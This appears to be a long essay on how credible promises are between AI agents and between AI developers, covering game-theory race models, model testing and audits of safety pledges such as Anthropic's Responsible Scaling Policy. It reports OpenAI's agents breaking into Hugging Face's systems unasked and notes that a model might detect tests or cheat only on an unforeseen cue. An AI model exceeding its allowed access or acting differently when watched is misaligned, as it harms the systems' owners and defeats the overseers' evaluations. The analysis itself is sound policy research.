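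The messages may have worked partly by correcting small models' unusual tendency to keep switching actions. Without messages, two of the models switched in more than 90% of rounds, even in a game where one action was always better. Some of the effect did not depend on promises. When Lorè and colleagues replaced the other player's latest message to one of these models, Qwen 2.5 7B, with unrelated text, its expected switching still fell by 7.4 percentage points, compared with 12.9 for the real message.

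### Commitment devices for software

Unlike a person's mind, a program's code can be published for others to read. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a program that can read the other's program before acting. Suppose two fishing companies each submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, both earn 3. If one company submitted a different program, its rival's program would defect, and the company would earn at most 1. Inspectable code can therefore sustain cooperation even in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where a costless promise has no effect.

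This works only if the players can understand the code. A language model consists largely of billions of numbers, and reading them does not reveal what it will do. Researchers can sometimes find parts that affect its behavior. Lorè and colleagues identified a pattern of activity inside Qwen that differed between cooperative and self-interested messages, and removing it raised switching in the prisoner's dilemma from 6% to 70%. They don't claim to know exactly what the pattern represents. Finding it also required access to the model's internals.

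A model could instead hand its decision to a short script that the rival can read. The rival would then have to verify that the script controlled the boats and that the company could not override it.

The rival could also ask for a copy of the model and test it. If the copy never cheated in 1,000 independent simulated nights, the rival could be about 95% confident that it would cheat on fewer than 3 in 1,000 similar nights. That estimate might not apply to the real night, since the model might detect the tests or cheat only in response to a cue that the rival had not thought to include. The owner could also replace the model or give it new instructions after the test. An owner may not want to hand over a copy, since the rival could use it to look for ways to exploit the model.

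Software can also keep a complete record of its promises and actions, with digital signatures that reveal later changes. But models that kept their word in one of Shi and colleagues' games broke it in another, so a good record in small matters may be weak evidence of how a model will act in large ones. Exploiters also have reason to keep promises that require little of them until a valuable opportunity arises. An owner could run many copies and show only the best record. If each copy kept half its promises at random, about one in a thousand would keep ten in a row. A new version of a model may have the same name as the old one but behave differently.

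An agent that doesn't intend to cheat may still fail to keep its word. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines agents that promise things they cannot do, including when they will no longer be running at the time they need to act. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) reports tests in a simulated workplace, where larger models and those that reasoned before answering dropped a promise when anyone directly told them to, even someone to whom they had promised nothing. An agent can guard against this by keeping a record of what it has promised and to whom, if it also has a rule about who may release it from a promise.

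## Which game AI developers are playing, and what their talk can achieve in it

An AI developer may promise its rivals that it will take time over safety if they do. How much they should trust that promise depends on the developer's payoffs, and a modest change in those payoffs can make an uninformative promise believable.

### When a careless win is worth less

Suppose two developers can each race or hold back. The payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and a developer that races while its rival holds back earns the highest, T = 5. Now suppose that winning carelessly also carries an expected loss of *d*, perhaps because the developer's system might fail disastrously. This loss reduces only T, which becomes 5 − *d*.

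If *d* is below 2, the developer earns more than 3 by racing against a rival that holds back, so it is an exploiter. If *d* is above 2, the developer prefers to hold back as long as its rival does, so it faces a stag hunt. It will then hold back only if it thinks the probability that its rival will do the same is at least 1/(*d* − 1).

| Expected loss *d* | T | Game | Confidence needed to hold back | Self-committing? | Self-signalling? |
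|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Prisoner's dilemma | No level is enough | No | No |
| 3 | 2 | Stag hunt | 1/2 | Yes | No |
| 5 | 0 | Stag hunt | 1/4 | Yes | Yes |

All three developers might make the same promise. At a loss of 1, the promise is worthless unless something penalizes a breach. At a loss of 3, the developer is in the position of Aumann's hunter. Even if it had already decided to race, it would want its rival to hold back, because it would then earn 2 instead of 1. A developer that plans to race prefers its rival to race too only when the loss *d* exceeds 4.

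The rival does not know *d*. A developer that calls the technology dangerous is in effect claiming that its own *d* is large, but an exploiter would also want its rival to think its *d* is large.

This illustration leaves out degrees of caution, differences in ability, later rounds and any third developer. It also assumes that a careless win harms only the winner, and only when the rival held back. If any race instead lowers both developers' payoffs by *d*, whoever wins, then T is 5 − *d*, P is 1 − *d* and S is −*d*. The game still becomes a stag hunt when *d* exceeds 2, and the confidence needed is the same. But T now exceeds P by 4 however large *d* is, so a developer that plans to race always wants its rival to hold back. The promise is therefore never self-signalling, even when the shared danger gives both developers a good reason to cooperate.

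### How researchers have modelled the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team chooses a safety level *s* from 0 to 1. A team's score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

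Suppose there are *n* teams, their capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and μ, and no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than a rival's win. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε in the 1/*n* of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

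*s* = μ/(*en*),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With μ at 2 and enmity at its maximum of 1, two teams take every precaution. Five teams choose a safety level of only 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. Halving the enmity between the five brings it down to 20%.

Information makes the race more dangerous. For the two teams that took every precaution, the chance of disaster rises from zero to 33% if each learns its own capability, and to 42% if each also learns the other's. A leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. This matters for promises because evidence that a developer is holding back may also reveal how much progress it has made.

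At full enmity, a team gets nothing when a rival wins, so it wants its rivals to be careful no matter how careless it is itself. Any team would therefore promise caution.

Others think the danger is great enough to change the game. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. They hold that a state should prefer mutual restraint to racing ahead while the other holds back, and that even a mild preference is enough for their argument. But whether governments actually rank the outcomes this way is disputed.

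*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each pause or race, where racing carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe that harms both. Which game they are playing depends on how bad each state thinks losing control would be. If the states are closely matched and the perceived cost of catastrophe is low, both race. At higher costs, each may be willing to pause only if it trusts the other to do so. If the cost is high enough, each pauses whatever the other does, and no promise is necessary. When one state is well ahead, it can also happen that the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

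Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost is rising. They cite a March 2023 open letter calling for a pause, which drew over 30,000 signatures, and polls in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. This is good evidence about researchers and the public, but weaker evidence about the few people who decide whether to race.

### Agreements with sanctions

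*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies a race in which an unsafe developer works faster but may lose everything in a disaster. Suppose it works 1.5 times as fast, and let *r* be the risk of disaster. The final prize is much larger than the earnings along the way, so we can count only the prize. If R is set at 1, then T is 3(1 − *r*), P is 1.5(1 − *r*) and S is about zero, so which game the developers are playing depends on *r*.

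| Risk of disaster | Game |
|---|---|
| Below 33% | Both developers do better if both race |
| 33% to 67% | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 67% to 78% | Stag hunt in which racing is the less risky choice |
| Above 78% | Stag hunt in which safety is the less risky choice |

Han and colleagues treat the range from 33% to 78% as a single dilemma, in which safety would be better for both developers but unsafe development spreads. Their payoffs imply that the range contains two games, one of them a stag hunt, and a promise could help developers coordinate only in that one. Even there, the promise is not self-signalling, because a developer's payoff from unsafe development is always twice as high when the other is safe (T) as when both are unsafe (P).

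These boundaries depend heavily on how the model counts the prize. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a similar race. In a single round, two unsafe players earn 2 each and two safe players earn 1 each. Over the whole race, two safe players expect 59 each, while two unsafe players expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Mutual safety is therefore better once the risk of disaster exceeds about 13%, compared with 33% in the model of Han and colleagues. The threshold is lower mainly because the calculation adds up the whole race, so finishing sooner does not increase the prize per round.

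Han and colleagues then let developers agree, before they start, to be safe. The agreement takes effect only if both accept it, and a developer that accepts and then races is sanctioned, which slows it down. The sanction is imposed either by its rival, which also slows itself down somewhat by doing so, or by an outside institution.

When the risk is moderate, the most successful strategy is to accept the agreement, keep it and punish a partner that breaks it, but to race against anyone who refuses to sign. A developer therefore can't exploit a careful rival by refusing. In the Purdue experiment, by contrast, players who announced "not sure" could exploit the people whom the audits held to their word. When the risk is low, developers decline the agreement and race openly. Han and colleagues consider this freedom an advantage over punishing all risk-taking, which in their model would suppress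 innovation that benefits everyone.

The agreements work less well if punishing a cheat slows the punisher as much as the cheat, and some developers then sign and race anyway. The model also assumes that developers discover every breach and can respond to it, but a real company usually cannot slow a competitor's research. Han and colleagues suggest damaging the cheat's public reputation instead, or relying on legal contracts or a body such as the European Union.

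### What would make cooperation easier

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three worked at OpenAI, list five factors that favour cooperation between AI companies. One is high trust, which is the listener's belief *p*. The others concern the payoffs. Companies cooperate more easily when they share large gains from cooperating (a high R), lose little if a rival exploits them (a high S), gain little by exploiting a rival (a low T), and share large losses if everybody defects (a low P). In a stag hunt, each of these changes in the payoffs lowers the confidence a company needs, which is

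(P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T)).

Talk can raise trust, but it does not by itself change the payoffs. Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also gain by being first, do not race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and the market make those companies bear more of the cost of unsafe products. In the example with *d*, such rules would raise the loss from a careless win, but they would do little about a disaster too large for any company to pay for.

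Askell and colleagues also recommend joint research on safety, more outside oversight, incentives to meet safety standards, and correcting mistaken beliefs about the race. Correcting these beliefs matters because a developer that wrongly thinks its rivals are reckless may race even though everyone would have preferred to hold back. They acknowledge that being first may bring little advantage in AI, which would give developers less reason to race.

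### Why AI developers have a harder time than fishing companies

A patrol can see a boat on the spawning ground, but a training run takes place inside a data centre that an outsider may not know exists. To trust a promise of restraint, a rival has to check the systems it knows about and rule out the existence of others. Even if a developer is open about every model it has published, the rival may still be unsure about unpublished ones.

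Reputation also does less to make developers keep their promises if the race will soon be over. Askell and colleagues note that very rapid progress could make AI development more like a game played once. A breach might give the developer a lead that its rivals could never close, after which it would no longer need their trust. Suppose a developer with a discount factor of 0.8 and a 50% chance of being found out gains 2 by breaking its promise and expects to lose 4 in future trust. If the breach is more than 50% likely to put it permanently out of reach, the expected loss falls below 2 and reputation no longer deters it, even without counting the value of the lead itself.

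Competition law complicates the most useful promise a developer could make, "we will hold back if you do". Such laws exist partly to stop rivals from colluding against their customers, and an agreement between competitors to delay their products may look like collusion even if its purpose is safety. Askell and colleagues point out that companies can agree on a level of precaution and still compete in research. An agreement on precautions may therefore be easier to defend than one on pace. Lawyers may still prefer a vague announcement that mentions no rival to an explicit conditional promise.

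A public announcement also reaches governments, customers, investors and recruits, and Farrell and Gibbons showed that a second audience can make a speaker more or less honest. If a promise of restraint helps a developer hire researchers and fend off regulation, an exploiter gets these benefits too, so a rival has less reason to believe that the speaker intends to hold back. Investors who dislike delay make the promise more costly but, like the fishing company's lenders, do not necessarily make it more honest.

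### Ways to show benign intent

Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, argues that a statement of ethical principles signals ethical intent only if companies that make such statements reliably behave differently from companies that don't, meaning that the likelihood ratio differs from 1. Rosenstock suggests asking how easily a company could send the signal without doing what it stands for. A signal that works at first may stop working once people reward it, because companies then have a reason to send it without the behaviour. If sending a signal puts a company at too great a disadvantage, a careful company that sends it may not survive the competition. Outsiders can also learn from actions that a company doesn't intend as signals. Rosenstock offers a way of judging signals but has not tested which ones work.

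Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the 2019 paper with Askell, later proposed some practical steps in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*. He asks what would let outsiders be confident that a developer is no serious danger to them. They would need to know that it won't cause a catastrophe by accident or let thieves cause one with its technology, and that its statements about risks and uses are complete and accurate. They would also need to know that it isn't planning harm, and that if this changed, there would be visible signs early enough for others to act.

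The evidence for all this may expose trade secrets, private data or security weaknesses. Brundage therefore suggests using neutral auditors, who can confirm a claim without publishing all the evidence, and exchanging information in small steps as trust grows. Governments would track the large amounts of computing power that advanced AI requires, to make secret projects harder. Brundage would also pay whistleblowers anywhere in the world who expose false claims. This would make cheats easier to catch, but Brundage recognizes that it might also encourage false accusations.

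Checking on a rival in this way has precedents. Inspectors visit chemical factories to confirm that nobody is making weapons there, without revealing the owners' secrets. The United States and the Soviet Union ran a joint experiment to see whether they could detect each other's underground nuclear tests. Brundage recommends similar trials for AI, starting with companies.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider a harder promise. Suppose the United States seems likely to develop AI that would let it dominate every other country indefinitely. They ask how it could credibly promise not to use that advantage to threaten other countries' survival. They doubt such an advantage is possible, but a rival that feared it might start a war to prevent it.

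Burning money fails for much the same reason as on the lake. Suppose the United States would lose 10 in a preventive war, and an aggressive American government would gain 30 by dominating its rival. That government would burn up to 40 to pass for a restrained one, because it would gain 30 and avoid losing 10. A restrained government would burn only up to 10, to avoid the war. Any sunk cost large enough to deter the aggressive government would therefore also deter the restrained one. A penalty of at least 30 for breaking the promise would work, and a government that kept its word would never pay it.

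But the penalty has to remain large after the balance of power has changed. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. A sum that matters today might be trivial to a country that AI has made enormously rich, and other countries might be too weak to collect it. They also describe a type shift problem, in which a restrained government may become aggressive or be replaced by an aggressive one. If the rival would lose 10 from war and 100 from domination, it should tolerate at most a 10% chance of such a shift.

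One of Patell and Guest's more speculative proposals is to keep many American AI chips in a country that the United States does not control. American developers could use the chips remotely, but the host country could destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. An aggressive United States might still try to seize them first. Patell and Guest also consider weapons that can fire only in response to an attack, though a rival would need to be sure that there were no ordinary weapons in reserve.

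The hardest rival to reassure is one that is almost certain the United States will get the advantage and use it. A rival that put the probability of this at 90% would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 81 to bring it down to 10%. Patell and Guest think reassurance might still be possible, but only with a great deal of policy effort and technical breakthroughs. They expect real governments to be much less certain. A rival that started at 15% would need a ratio of only about 1.6 to reach 10%, roughly what Charness's students achieved by ticking a box. Even weak signals could help prevent a war in that case, provided the rival did not expect an aggressive government to send them just as often.

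### Evidence that would tell the games apart

If developers are racing, that is very weak evidence of which game they are playing. The table shows what a developer would do in each game if it knew what its rival was doing.

| Game | Rival holds back | Rival races | Offered an enforceable agreement that binds both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both prefer racing | Races | Races | Refuses |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Races | Races | Accepts |
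| Stag hunt | Holds back | Races | Accepts |
| Restraint is always best | Holds back | Holds back | Does not need it |

The first three games make the same prediction when the rival races, so the most useful evidence would be how a developer responds once outsiders have confirmed that its rival has stopped. If the developer also slows down, it is probably not an exploiter. If it speeds up, it probably is, although it may have doubted that the pause would last. To interpret its response, we would need to know what the developer had planned before the rival stopped.

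Even an exploiter would accept an enforceable agreement, because it earns 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race, so a developer's support for one is less informative than its refusal. Refusal suggests that the developer prefers the race or does not trust whoever would enforce the agreement, and its objections to particular terms might show which.

Internal records could also help, particularly risk estimates that a developer made before it had any reason to publish them. Ideally, these would show how large a loss the developer expected from a careless win and how much of that loss it expected to bear itself. Shelving a profitable product because of such an estimate would be better evidence than the estimate alone, and better still if the developer was not comfortably ahead at the time. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports that losing ground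 led players to develop unsafely, so a leader's caution may not last once a rival overtakes it.

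## How far AI developers kept their pledges of 2023 to early 2026

AI developers have made public pledges about safety since 2023, and enough time has passed to compare some of these pledges with what the developers did. This comparison is more direct evidence than any estimate of the developers' payoffs. But many of the pledges were vague, outsiders could check only some of them, and no company faced a set penalty for breaking one.

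### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to have people attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour (red-teaming) and to share information about risks with governments and one another. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Someone who stole the weights could run the model.

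Some of these promises were much more precise than others. A company either includes its AI systems in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, or it doesn't, but a promise of "advancing privacy" is harder to judge. Read literally, the July version applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company that never overtook GPT-4 would have had little to do. The September version covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best.

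The White House set up no monitoring, and only one of the eight commitments required companies to report anything to the public. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for evidence in documents that the 16 companies had chosen to release by the end of 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, using the original wording, and two researchers separately scored every company on each item. The two agreed on 363 of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

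The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, at 13%.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Label AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on capabilities, limits and risks | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 53% |
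| Red-team models | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% |

Many companies got full marks for labelling audio and images because they make neither. The two figures for model weights apparently differ because Wang and colleagues gave Palantir 0% in one place and 100% in another. With either score for Palantir, at least ten of the 16 companies scored 0% for model weights.

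A score of zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept its promise. The company may still have kept it, and it may have good reason not to describe its security. The low score for rewarding outsiders is harder to excuse, since a bounty attracts few reports if nobody knows about it. Some companies may still have done more than they made clear. Salesforce, for example, runs a bug bounty programme but got no point for including its AI systems, because it did not specify that the programme covers them.

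The scores can also be too generous, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other actions undermined them. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

### The Seoul and Chinese commitments

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They agreed to set red lines, meaning levels of risk that their models should not cross, and to plan what they would do if a model reached one. According to a primer on such promises from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, all 16 announced that they intended to have safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Outsiders could check this more easily than most of the White House commitments, because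 they could see whether a company had published a framework.

The best available tally is in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI. In early 2026 they counted 11 companies that had followed Anthropic in adopting a framework of this kind, for a total of 12. Even if all 12 had signed in Seoul, at least four of the 16 signatories still had no such framework a year after the deadline. The tally does not measure whether the frameworks contain real red lines or whether the companies follow them.

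Only one Chinese company, Zhipu, signed the commitments in Seoul. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a separate set of AI Safety Commitments. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, found that some of the wording was identical to that of the Seoul commitments. The Chinese companies also promised red-teaming, openness about what their models can and cannot do, and internal bodies responsible for safety. They went further on data security and open-source models, but the Seoul commitments put much more emphasis on red lines.

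Breaking the Chinese commitments might hurt a company more than breaking the Seoul ones. An industry alliance guided by China's technology ministry organized them, and Singer notes that its earlier recommendations became the basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that ignored the commitments might therefore annoy its future regulator. But Singer wrote only a month after the signing, too early to judge compliance. Nobody seems to have scored the companies since then in the way Wang and colleagues scored the White House signatories.

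### If-then commitments

The frameworks promised in Seoul rely largely on if-then commitments. The developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delay development or release until they are. The Carnegie Endowment primer gives the example of a model that could guide a malicious amateur through making a chemical or biological weapon. A developer might promise to release such a model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get this help from it, and to store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them.

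The "if" condition is difficult to test. The best test would be to ask amateurs to make a weapon with and without the model's help, but that would be too dangerous. Researchers can instead have people attempt similar steps with a harmless substitute, which is slow and expensive, or give the model a biology exam, which is quick. A model that fails the exam is probably not dangerous, but one that passes may or may not be. Developers can allow for this uncertainty by acting when a model comes near the threshold, before they are sure it has crossed it.

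Developers can make these commitments even if they disagree about how soon dangerous models will arrive, or whether they will arrive at all. This helps to get commitments signed, but it also makes a signature less informative. Suppose a pause would cost a company $1 billion, and the company thinks it has a 1 in 20 chance of ever having to pause. The promise then has an expected cost of $50 million if the company means to keep it, and perhaps less if it does not. Until the condition is met, a company that would keep the promise behaves the same way as one that would break it.

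The commitments also differ in how much they leave the company to decide later. In the versions the primer describes, OpenAI stated which levels of risk would stop it from releasing a model and which would stop it from developing the model further. Google DeepMind described dangerous capabilities and possible safeguards, but did not specify which safeguards each capability would require.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

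In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) defined a series of AI safety levels with increasingly strict safeguards. It promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not meet the requirements for the level its models had reached, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause. In a footnote, it ruled out using rivals' dangerous models as an excuse, because that would encourage a race to the bottom. It would loosen the policy substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as if a rogue state was about to cause a catastrophe with AI.

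In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic described its own policy as unilateral and the promised pause as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

Later versions weakened it in stages.

| Version | If Anthropic's safeguards are not ready | If rivals go ahead without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Pause training or delay release | The promise still applies, except in an extreme emergency |
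| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | Reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime | Anthropic may lower its own requirements, if it acknowledges the danger and presses the US government to act |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Delay if Anthropic has a significant lead, or if all its close rivals have strong safeguards | No commitment to delay |

The wording on interim measures comes from version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). That version still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless adequate safeguards were in place.

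Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its existing safeguards, but it regards stronger ones as recommendations for the industry, which it "cannot commit to following" on its own. The two conditions for delay apply only to models that could, for example, fit two years of AI progress into one. The company also set public safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments", and promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

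In version 1.0, Anthropic promised to hold back regardless of what its rivals did. Under version 3.0, it would hold back if its close rivals were taking strong precautions, or if it was far enough ahead to lose little by waiting. A conditional cooperator in a stag hunt might well adopt such a policy. But the company requires strong evidence about every close rival, and admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether the conditions apply. An exploiter could therefore make the same promise and expect never to have to keep it.

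### Why Anthropic changed the policy

Anthropic mainly argues that one developer cannot make the industry safe by stopping alone. It says that if it paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. A player does worst by cooperating alone in both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, so Anthropic could make this argument whichever of the two games it thinks it is playing.

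Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement of version 3.0. It had found the thresholds harder to apply than expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. By the time longer laboratory studies ended, more powerful models were available. Governments had done less than the company had hoped, and it thought that some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible without their help. According to Firstpost, it also told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition".

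Another problem with the old policy, Williams and Freund write, was that it gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because the company would then have to pause. Nobody outside Anthropic had the authority to decide whether a model had crossed one. Two weeks before it published version 3.0, the company determined that its newest model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in its online record of changes that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like.

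Anthropic kept some costly parts of the policy. In May 2025 it activated the stricter safeguards for its third safety level, which included automated filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons. But in the same month it amended a footnote to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders from that level's security standard. It had also promised in 2023 to define the fourth level's capabilities and tests before training models that reached the third. By March 2025 it had described capabilities that would probably require the fourth level, but it had not worked out the safeguards. In February 2026 it said the higher levels were still largely undefined.

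### Was the promise broken?

Anthropic says it changed the policy before it reached the levels at which it expected the old requirements to become unworkable. The policy had always allowed amendments if the board approved them after consulting a trust set up to oversee the company. On this reading, Anthropic withdrew a promise without breaking it. But a promise usually binds because only the listener can release the speaker from it, and Anthropic's own board could release the company from this one.

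The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on. He quotes Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, who once told a critic who found the conditions for a pause unclear that they were very clear, and cited the sentence about pausing. Oliver Habryka, another critic, reports that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Hubinger has since maintained that he was describing what the conditions were, not promising that they would never change.

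Mowshowitz and Habryka do not think Anthropic should have kept the promise just because it had made it. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable, and that the company was right to abandon it but wrong to have published it. Both want the company to lose trust as a result. Mowshowitz gives it credit for announcing the change before the promise came due rather than quietly breaking the promise later.

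Williams and Freund were critical at first but became more favourable. They point out that an escape clause had made the promise conditional since version 2.0, and that the new policy lowered none of the safeguards already in place. They had also thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause. But they agree that many people thought the promise was binding and that the company did not correct them, and they worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

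The people who had believed Anthropic's promise lost the most when the company withdrew it. According to Mowshowitz, many people worried about AI had seen the promise as a compromise that made it acceptable for the company to go ahead for now, because it would have to pause if it could not meet the conditions. Anthropic faced criticism, unfavourable headlines and some loss of trust, but evidently preferred these to the risk of having to pause alone. We would expect this choice if the penalty for breaking a promise is small compared with the burden of keeping it.

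### The delayed release of Claude

An act can reveal more than a promise if it is costly for the company to perform. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), by researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied the four mechanisms that Quek tested to AI, and counted a public commitment to test one's models as a way of tying hands. Such a commitment ties a company's hands only if somebody will penalize the company for breaking it, and the White House commitments did not provide for anyone to do so.

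The CSET researchers' best-known example is an earlier decision by Anthropic, which had a version of its chatbot Claude before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 but did not release it to the public until 2023. They thought that by waiting, and giving up the revenue it might have earned, Anthropic had made its commitment to safety more credible. They considered the document on risks that OpenAI published with GPT-4 a less effective signal. One of the researchers, Helen Toner, was on OpenAI's board at the time.

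It is hard to know how much the delay cost Anthropic. The company might have earned a great deal by being first, but as a new company it may have needed more time to prepare a product anyway. The delay could also have been worthwhile commercially if a reputation for caution helped the company recruit researchers and raise money. As with the opening gift between fishing companies, giving up revenue distinguishes careful developers from others only if the loss is larger than what an exploiter would gain by being trusted.

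Critics also doubt that the delay slowed the race. Some suspect that people at OpenAI already knew what Claude could do, and that this may have encouraged them to release ChatGPT. There is little evidence for this, and even if it were true, it would not show that Anthropic was insincere, because a company can give up revenue in good faith without affecting what its rivals do.

Anthropic's later behaviour is a stronger reason for doubt. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Anthropic's leaders of giving investors and staff the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models. The company later released Claude 3 Opus and other models that it described as at the frontier. Others dispute that it ever made such a promise, since much of the evidence comes from private conversations. The delay may have shown that Anthropic was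 willing to hold back in 2022, but it was a poor guide to what the company would do once it had more competitors and more to lose.

### Did developers keep precise promises more often?

Precise White House commitments did not generally score higher than vague ones. Wang and colleagues gave 12 of the 16 companies a point for the very broad promise to advance AI safety research. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for red-teaming that covered every risk on the White House's list. Vague promises are easier to satisfy, and the researchers accepted modest evidence when the wording gave them little guidance, so these scores do not mean that precision makes companies less reliable.

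How costly a pledge was to keep seems to explain the scores better than how precise it was. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to sell the models. All 16 got a point for joining a forum on safety, because they belonged to a consortium run by a US government agency. But only OpenAI and Anthropic had made arrangements to share non-public information with the government. The history of Anthropic's policy fits the same pattern. The company says that the safeguards it activated in 2025 came at a reasonable cost, and that the requirements it dropped might have been impossible to meet alone.

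A breach is easier to notice when the promise is precise. In 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished a set of safety tests three days after a three-month deadline. If it had promised only to test its models regularly, nobody could have called the tests late. But precise promises are also easy to adjust, and the company responded by extending the interval between tests to six months, saying that haste had made the tests worse.

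It is hard to tell whether any of these pledges changed what companies did, since a company may promise what it already does, or sign early because signing will require few changes. The companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, and those that signed in September scored 45%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's practices were already closer to the commitments. But that group also had more large companies, which may publish more, and one of its members, Inflection, scored only 37%.

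If careful companies sign pledges more often than careless ones, a signature helps a rival predict a company's behaviour, even if signing doesn't change that behaviour. This selection effect doesn't help a government that wanted the pledge to change what the company does. Once almost every leading developer has signed, the signature no longer helps the rival either, although the date of signing might.

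Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they have done about each commitment, for example six months after making it, and say whether they would have done it anyway. Records from before the signing would make such claims easier to check. Scoring Apple on the 30 items in June 2024 and again a year later would have shown how its practices changed after it signed. Comparing that change with changes over the same period at similar companies that had not signed would have helped show how much of it was due to the pledge.

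## The pledges of late 2026 to slow down and admit outside evaluators

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause if its safeguards were not ready. By September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling on the whole industry to slow down. In July, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Several companies have since made new pledges, and some have taken steps that lost them time or money. To decide how much to trust them, a rival should ask whether a developer that meant to race would have taken each step, and what it would have lost by doing so.

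### What employees and executives said

In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They warned that automated AI research might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to control the results, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI progress. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers in one country, or worldwide, build AI above a given level of capability.

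None of the signatories promised to slow down. They wrote that every company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, which is true in both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. Even a company that would exploit others' restraint could sign sincerely, since it too would gain from an agreement that held everyone back. The signatures are evidence only against the possibility that the companies' leaders would rather race than have everyone hold back.

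The statement might still help. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because it would help establish common knowledge that the industry may need to coordinate. In a stag hunt, seeing rivals' senior staff on a public list could make restraint a little more likely. But most of the signatories do not decide when their employers train new models.

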